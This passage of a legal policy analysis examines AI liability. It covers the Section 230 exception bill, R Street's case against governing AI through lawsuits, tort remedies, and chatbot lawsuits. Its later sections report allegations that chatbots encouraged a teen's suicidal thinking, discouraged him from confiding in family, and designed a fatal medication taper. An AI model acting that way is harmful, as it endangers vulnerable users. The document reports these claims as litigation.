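The bill could also have raised legal costs for companies that used better software to moderate content. Platforms use language models to flag abusive posts and explain which rule a post broke, so a suit over a removed post would plausibly "involve" generative AI. The bill preserved only the weaker protection for good-faith removals, and according to the letter, nobody knows how a company would prove the good faith of an AI system.

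The signers also worried about state laws. In March 2023 a member of the Texas House introduced a bill that would have made online services civilly liable for letting Texans reach material that helps them obtain elective abortions. Section 230 would have blocked such a law. The coalition argued that under S. 1993, Texas could have enforced it against any service that offered its users generative AI tools. The First Amendment might still have protected the service, but probably after a longer legal fight.

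Some of this is overstated. The letter warns that the bill would make websites liable for "virtually all content posted to them", which, like Thierer and Weissmann, confuses losing immunity with losing a lawsuit. A judge might also have held that a post typed without AI help did not involve the network's AI, but the plaintiff would have needed only to allege a plausible connection to get past an early motion.

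This harm would have arisen even if Section 230 did not cover chatbot answers, because it concerns users' posts, which the statute plainly covers. Platforms would have been harmed first, and AI developers would then have lost customers, since a forum or dating site might have dropped an AI feature rather than risk its immunity. TechFreedom quoted its lawyer Ari Cohn as saying that cautious platforms would have to "revert entirely to pre-AI technology". Hawley and Blumenthal could have avoided most of the problem by limiting the exception to unlawful content that the service's own AI had generated.

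### The economic and China figures

Thierer and Weissmann wrote that the digital economy made up 10.3 percent of US GDP in 2021, and credited Section 230 with much of that success. The number is correct. Highfill and Surfield (2022), in *New and Revised Statistics of the U.S. Digital Economy, 2005–2021*, published by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), put the sector's value added at $2.41 trillion. But BEA defines the sector very broadly. *How Big Is the Digital Economy?* (2022) lists hardware, software, the margins of online retailers and digital services that customers pay for. Wholesale trade, manufacturing and retail were among the five largest contributors in 2022, according to a later BEA summary. The sector therefore includes companies that make routers or sell their own shoes online, which don't need immunity for what other people post.

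Even for the companies that do need Section 230, the figures show that a large industry grew up under it, not how much smaller the industry would have been without it. Thierer and Weissmann add that 18 of the world's 25 most valuable digital technology companies are American. But the United States already led in software and computer chips before 1996 and had more venture capital than anywhere else. Section 230 very probably helped sites that depend on users' posts, such as YouTube and Yelp. But the essay doesn't compare the United States with countries, or the industry with others, that had different liability rules, and some such comparison would be needed to show that Section 230 produced more growth than any other recent provision.

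The essay's supercomputer figures were out of date when it came out in December 2023. To show that China was gaining, the essay said that China had 227 of the world's 500 most powerful systems, "up from 219 six months ago", while the United States had fallen to "an all-time low at 118". The same numbers appear in a press release by TOP500 (2019), which ranks supercomputers twice a year. The TOP500 list of November 2023 showed the United States rising from 150 systems to 161 and China falling from 134 to 104.

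| TOP500 list | Systems in China | Systems in the US |
|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | 227 | 109 |
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 |
| November 2023 | 104 | 161 |

The figure of 118 was not the all-time low either. The 2019 release says "near its all-time low", and an earlier TOP500 report gives a lower figure, 109. Even in 2019, the American machines had more combined computing power than the Chinese ones, with 37.8 percent of the list's total against 31.9 percent.

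The newer counts understate China's strength because China had stopped submitting its best machines. insideHPC's *New TOP500 HPC List* (2023) notes that China was known to have built exascale computers, the fastest class, without entering them. The 2023 list therefore doesn't prove that China was falling behind, but it does remove the evidence that Thierer and Weissmann offered for the opposite. Neither list measures the effect of liability law.

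Their other evidence was a series of foreign open-source models, including new ones from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and 01.AI. They also cited Falcon 180B from the United Arab Emirates, which was 2.5 times larger than Meta's LLaMA-2, and concluded that this was "how quickly America lost supremacy in open source AI". A larger model isn't necessarily better, though. They were right to take DeepSeek seriously, since it later became a major competitor. But S. 1993 never became law, so foreign developers could evidently catch up for reasons unrelated to Section 230.

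### Growth without settled immunity

The American AI industry has grown enormously since 2023, although no court has confirmed that Section 230 covers chatbots. OpenAI appeared to be worth almost $30 billion when Volokh wrote about its ability to survive lawsuits, and investors have since valued it at hundreds of billions. This growth counts against the claim that AI companies couldn't operate without immunity. It is much weaker evidence about small firms, because the industry's revenue doesn't reflect startups that never launched for fear of lawsuits. It also doesn't show what the bill would have done to social networks and other sites, which kept their immunity for users' posts throughout.

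Meanwhile, the protection that Thierer wants to preserve has become less valuable. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit dismissed Meta's appeal in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), part of litigation involving thousands of suits that accuse social media companies of addicting and harming young users. The court held that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability, not immunity from suit". The Ninth Circuit is the federal appeals court for the western states, including California, where many AI companies have their headquarters.

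Immunity from suit is a right not to face trial. A defendant who is wrongly denied it can usually appeal at once, because an appeal after the trial would come too late to protect that right. A defence to liability is only a reason why the defendant should win, so an appeals court can correct a mistake about it after the final judgment. Meta argued that the statute's words "no cause of action may be brought" bar the suit itself. Judge Nguyen replied that this sentence only overrides inconsistent state laws, and that Congress grants immunity from suit explicitly when it means to. She cited an antitrust statute that gives certain defendants a right not to bear the cost of "discovery and trial". The federal appeals court in Denver had also concluded, in 2016, that Section 230 does not grant immunity from suit.

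Judges can still dismiss claims early under Section 230. The trial judge in the Meta litigation had dismissed some claims this way and called the statute "a fairly significant limitation" on others. But a company loses the right to appeal immediately when the judge refuses to dismiss a claim. It can ask the judge for permission to appeal early, but Meta had tried that at a previous stage and failed.

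Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope argues in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) that the decision will hurt services "without Meta's deep pockets". Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) makes the same point and cites Jeff Kosseff, who wrote a book about the statute. Kosseff says Congress added the "no cause of action" sentence late in the drafting to prevent litigation, whereas Nguyen had treated it as a minor modification. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, argues instead that if companies could appeal each ruling separately, they could prolong cases indefinitely and make them more expensive.

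The decision makes Thierer's fear of legal costs more reasonable, since a small company with a good Section 230 defence may now have to go through discovery and a trial before an appeals court will consider that defence. But it means that S. 1993 would have taken less legal protection from AI developers than he and Weissmann supposed, at least in the western states.

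## Which remedies does Thierer accept when AI causes harm?

In two R Street studies from spring 2023, before Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Thierer offered lawsuits under existing law as part of his alternative to licences and new agencies. He does not argue that AI companies should escape responsibility for the harm they cause. In *Getting AI Innovation Culture Right*, Thierer (2023) wrote that American courts provide "countless remedies for actual harms that may develop". A month later, he listed the main ones in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (Thierer, 2023).

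Thierer's model is the computer industry. He pointed out that the United States has no "Federal Computer Commission", yet the law offers many remedies when a computer causes harm. He allowed that AI might eventually need some rules in advance, but he wanted the country to try existing remedies first.

### The remedies on his list

Thierer's list of common law remedies names seven areas of law without explaining them. In simplified form, they work like this:

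| Remedy | When it applies | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Product liability | A defect in a product injures somebody | A home robot leaves the factory with a faulty sensor and breaks its owner's arm |
| Design defect | The whole product line is more dangerous than it reasonably needed to be | The manufacturer built every robot without a sensor that detects people |
| Failure to warn | The seller didn't disclose a foreseeable danger | A company knows that its symptom checker often misses strokes in young adults and doesn't tell users |
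| Negligence | Somebody didn't take reasonable care | A hospital starts using an AI triage system without testing it |
| Breach of warranty | A product doesn't do what the seller promised | A company sells dictation software as accurate enough for prescriptions, and it changes the doses |
| Contract law | One party breaks an agreement | An AI company trains a model on files it had agreed to keep private |
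| Property law | Somebody interferes with another person's property | A delivery drone keeps landing in the wrong garden |

The list overlaps, since design defects and failure to warn are both kinds of product liability. A plaintiff claiming a design defect must also prove more than the word "defect" suggests. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains that influential guidance for judges, published in 1998, moved these claims to a "risk-utility" test that resembles negligence. A court weighs the danger of the design against the cost and drawbacks of a safer one. If a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts, the court might ask whether the company could have made it end such conversations without making it useless to novelists and nurses. Treating a chatbot as a product therefore doesn't make its maker liable for every injury connected with it.

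Thierer would also keep the government's existing powers to act after harm occurs. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue "unfair or deceptive" business practices, and state attorneys general enforce similar state laws. Several agencies can order recalls. In February 2023, for example, the federal road safety regulator required Tesla to update the self-driving software in more than 300,000 cars, which Tesla could do over the internet. Thierer also counts on civil rights law to deal with discriminatory algorithms, and on insurers to press companies to reduce their risks.

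Thierer bases his confidence in the courts largely on John Villasenor, a Brookings Institution scholar who wrote in 2014, in a discussion of driverless cars, that courts facing new product liability questions "have generally gotten things right". But chatbots fit less easily into product liability than a car that hits a pedestrian, because they cause harm through words, and judges have much less experience of treating words as a defective product.

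Even in 2023, Thierer saw lawsuits as both a reason not to regulate AI and a threat to it. He wrote that liability law would certainly come to cover AI, and that the real question was whether it would impose "too great a burden" in such a litigious country. He had raised the same worry in a 2016 Slate essay, *When the Trial Lawyers Come for the Robot Cars*.

### The R Street article against governing AI by lawsuit

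R Street's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership*, an article from November 13, 2025, treats litigation mainly as a threat. It describes relying on courts to govern AI as "an institutional mismatch masquerading as principle". Texas Law's *Kevin Frazier in the Media* lists Frazier, a fellow in AI and law at the University of Texas, as a co-author but doesn't name anyone else. The article resembles Thierer's work in places, for example in holding up the Clinton administration's 1997 internet policy as a model, but his authorship is unconfirmed.

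The article first criticizes lawsuits for their cost and delay. Companies will spend years fighting over access to proprietary systems, then over expert witnesses, then on appeal. By the time a court sets a precedent, the technology will have changed. Many defendants will settle instead, often confidentially, so other developers will learn little about how to avoid the same mistake. The article cites asbestos, tobacco, pesticides and small aircraft as industries where decades of lawsuits brought late compensation and little clear guidance.

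Lawsuits are slow, but they can change a company's behaviour long before a verdict. In November 2025, Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with them. It was then defending several suits by parents, none of which had reached a jury. Regulators and journalists were also pressing the company, so the suits alone don't explain the change.

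The third complaint is about causation. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant recommends a fatal dose. The error might come from the laboratory that built the model, the firm that adapted it for medicine, or the hospital that connected it to patients' records. Each will blame the others, and a startup can't estimate its share of the risk in advance. The difficulty is real but not new, since courts have long divided responsibility among the makers of parts, the manufacturers of finished goods and the shops that sell them. The article also suggests a partial solution: the companies could allocate responsibility among themselves in standard contracts.

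The article is less reliable on numbers. It says that lawyers and overhead take "seventy to eighty cents of every dollar" of tort costs. A 2022 study for the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, which campaigns against excessive litigation, found that they took 47 cents and claimants received 53. In 2003 the consultancy Tillinghast-Towers Perrin estimated that claimants received 46 cents, of which 22 covered economic losses such as medical bills and lost wages. One can get to 70 or 80 cents only by leaving out compensation for pain and suffering, which also goes to the injured person.

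The article also reports that tort costs grew by seven percent a year between 2016 and 2022, "nearly double GDP growth". US GDP in current dollars grew by about 5.5 percent a year over that period, so tort costs grew faster, but well short of twice as fast. The Washington Examiner's *Plaintiffs' bar v. Sanity* (2026) makes a related mistake in calling the Chamber's $529 billion estimate for 2022 the "overhead" of mass tort litigation. That figure covers the whole tort system, from car accidents to product claims, and includes the money victims receive.

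Even on the lower figures, nearly half the money spent on the tort system goes to deciding who should get the rest. That is a good argument for cheaper ways of settling ordinary disputes, but a weaker one for limiting liability, because an injured person who loses the right to sue gets nothing.

### Too few lawsuits or too many?

The article makes two complaints that are hard to reconcile. It warns that "litigation floodgates" will open on developers, but it also argues that injured people increasingly can't get into court because judges are wary of intangible harms, arbitration clauses keep consumers' disputes out of court, and plaintiffs with small, scattered losses struggle to bring class actions.

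Both can be true of different people. A job applicant whom an algorithm unfairly rejected may never get a hearing, while the parents of a dead teenager can sue in state court with a lawyer who takes a share of any award. But if so, the barriers mostly stop claims over intangible harm, the claims the article most wants to limit, and much of the flood is claims over physical injury. The article accepts that some liability is necessary "when defective systems cause tangible injuries".

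### The AI LEAD Act and the proposed alternatives

Among bills in Congress, the article mainly criticizes the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and let people sue under federal law when one harms them. R Street objects that it would impose "vague duties of care", making developers liable if they failed to meet open-ended standards. It argues that developers would then follow the strictest reading of each standard, and the public would wait longer for better healthcare and cheaper legal services.

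Ordinary negligence law, which is on Thierer's 2023 list, also has an open-ended standard. It requires "reasonable care", and courts decide case by case what that means. A vague standard can make companies too cautious, but anyone who accepts negligence suits against AI companies needs a reason other than vagueness to reject a federal duty of care. One possible reason is that a new federal right to sue would add to state law and bring more cases. Another is that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means in building a language model, but that problem exists under state law too.

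Instead of lawsuits, the article recommends disclosure rules that get stricter as the stakes rise, "sandboxes" where companies can test products under supervision, technical standards written by industry, and quick, cheap ways to settle common disputes. Courts would enforce the resulting standards and punish egregious misconduct.

These measures could prevent some injuries, and developers would know from clear standards what to do before anybody sues. The proposal for quick redress is the least developed, although it matters most to somebody already injured. The article doesn't explain who would run the scheme, who would pay for it, or whether a victim could refuse its decision and sue. Industry standards also depend on tort law for much of their force, because a company has more reason to follow a voluntary testing standard if ignoring it would count against the company in a negligence suit.

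### Settled law and new theories

One can reconcile Thierer's 2023 studies with the 2025 article by reading both as arguing that courts should apply settled law to concrete injuries but shouldn't make AI policy through new theories of liability. In 2023 Thierer wrote about "actual harms", and the 2025 article recommends using existing consumer, civil rights, contract and property law and rejects "broad-based new liability schemes".

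Thierer praised the common law because it "evolves to meet new technological concerns", but the article denies that regulation by litigation is "adaptive common law evolution". It relies on the legal scholar George Priest, who regretted the transformation of tort law in the 1960s and 1970s. Modern product liability, the first remedy on Thierer's list, largely took shape during that transformation. A rule against new theories of liability would have kept it out of the courts when it was new.

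A defective medical tool is the easiest case for the reconciliation. If a company sells software to detect seizures and a flaw makes it miss one, an injured patient can sue for design defect, failure to warn or breach of warranty. A general chatbot is a harder case. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a suit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, and that this amounted to practising medicine without a licence. Her death is a concrete injury, and a claim that OpenAI failed to warn her would be conventional. The idea that software can practise medicine is much newer, and a court could reject it while still hearing a failure-to-warn claim.

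A defamatory answer meets only one half of the rule. Defamation is among the oldest torts, so the law is settled, but a damaged reputation isn't a tangible injury. The article counts "reputational damage from algorithmic errors" among the intangible harms and warns against liability for "every controversial algorithmic output". Thierer's list doesn't mention defamation, although it ends with "other torts".

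Judges also disagree about how much a reader's scepticism should protect the company. ChatGPT's disclaimers helped OpenAI defeat Mark Walters's lawsuit in Georgia. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the German court that ruled against Google's AI summaries rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves.

### Chatbots and self-harm

Suits over suicide are the hardest test of the rule, because the injury is concrete but the company's responsibility for it is contested. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output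 was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design had caused the death.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old boy allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They rely on design defect, failure to warn and negligence, all of which are on Thierer's list. OpenAI denies responsibility and argues that the boy misused the product. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the families who have sued since, announced three more suits in October, including a negligence claim over the death of a 15-year-old. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits against the company.

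Faegre Drinker's *Potential Challenges to State AI Laws; Senate Hearing on AI* (2025) describes such suits as applying "traditional liability theories". The legal categories are traditional, but a court must still decide whether a conversation can be a defective product and whether it caused a person's suicide. The first case about any new technology extends old law in this way. The R Street article calls parents who bring these suits well-intentioned but argues that their faith in litigation is misplaced. It doesn't say whether their claims fall within its exception for tangible injuries.

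Thierer's reaction to a social media case suggests how narrowly he reads settled law. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman, K.G.M., who said she had become addicted to their services as a child. The Institute for Family Studies' *Big Tech Goes to Trial and Loses* (2026) reports that the jury found negligence and a failure to warn. Her lawyers avoided Section 230 by focusing on design features such as autoplay rather than on what other users had posted. She won $3 million in damages and another $3 million in punitive damages. The judge refused a new trial in June, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies have appealed.

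Thierer predicted that such cases would "unleash a trial lawyer bonanza" of "(mostly frivolous) lawsuits" (quoted in Brown 2026, *#Addiction*). He joked that tort lawyers would replace their car crash billboards with ones asking "Addicted to the Internet?" He may turn out to be right about later plaintiffs, but the K.G.M. jury relied on two of the remedies he had recommended for AI three years earlier. His objection must therefore be to how far courts stretch these remedies, and neither 2023 study explains how a judge would know when a court has stretched them too far.

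### State enforcement and misuse by third parties

State governments have begun to use the consumer protection powers that Thierer wanted to keep. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida did in June, according to Tech Policy Press. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The suits fit Thierer's 2023 argument that existing law should hold developers to their safety promises.

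Misuse by other people is a separate problem. A woman has sued OpenAI in Florida, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman who attacked Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI answers that it couldn't have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A 2026 White House framework for AI legislation would limit the states' power to hold developers liable when third parties misuse their models. This would address the fear Thierer and Weissmann illustrate with their Tony Danza example, that a company would be held liable for a user's bad intentions.

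A broad limit of this kind could also block fairly ordinary negligence claims. Tort law sometimes holds a company responsible for failing to guard against a crime it could foresee, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock after several burglaries. By contrast, Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push by some senators to hold both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable when somebody misuses the models.

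### The debate over tort law

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, thinks existing tort law is too lenient on AI developers. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that a negligence suit can fail because the plaintiff must identify a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take, and for some dangers nobody knows of one. He would hold developers strictly liable for certain harms, so they would pay even if they had been careful. He would also allow punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, since no court can collect damages after a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company or destroy the legal system.

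Weil's proposal is the sort of new theory that the R Street article opposes, but it addresses the complaint about vague duties, because under strict liability a court doesn't need to decide how much testing was reasonable. The company, which knows the technology best, decides how much to spend on safety and pays if it gets this wrong. The court would still have to decide what caused the harm, and the cost to developers could be much higher.

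Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School and two co-authors examined the existing law in a 2024 primer for RAND, a research organisation. They concluded that developers already face considerable liability if they don't take adequate precautions, and that those who fall behind the industry's best safety practices increase their legal risk. They also found substantial uncertainty about how courts will apply the old doctrines. Defeating new liability bills would leave that uncertainty in place.

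Other critics agree with R Street that courts are slow but disagree about what to do. Wilf-Townsend's *Don't Count on Courts to Rein In Unregulated AI* (2026) warns against reading too much into recent victories such as the verdicts against Meta and Google, arguing that courts can't keep pace with AI and that delay is already affecting outcomes. R Street treats slow courts as a reason to rely on markets and voluntary standards, but they are an equally good reason to regulate in advance, since a rule that prevents an injury doesn't depend on a trial years later.

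In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) criticises the investors David Sacks and Joe Lonsdale, rather than Thierer, for calling for liability and then treating it as an argument against regulation. He points out that aviation has both and needs both. He had made the same case at the May 2023 Senate hearing, when Senator Hawley asked why Congress shouldn't "just let people sue you". Marcus replied that this would make many lawyers wealthy and be too slow, because litigation "can take a decade or more".

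Marcus's criticism applies only partly to Thierer, who was willing to see Congress amend existing law if "novel or persistent problems" developed. But if a lawsuit takes ten years, Congress could wait that long to learn whether existing law is enough.
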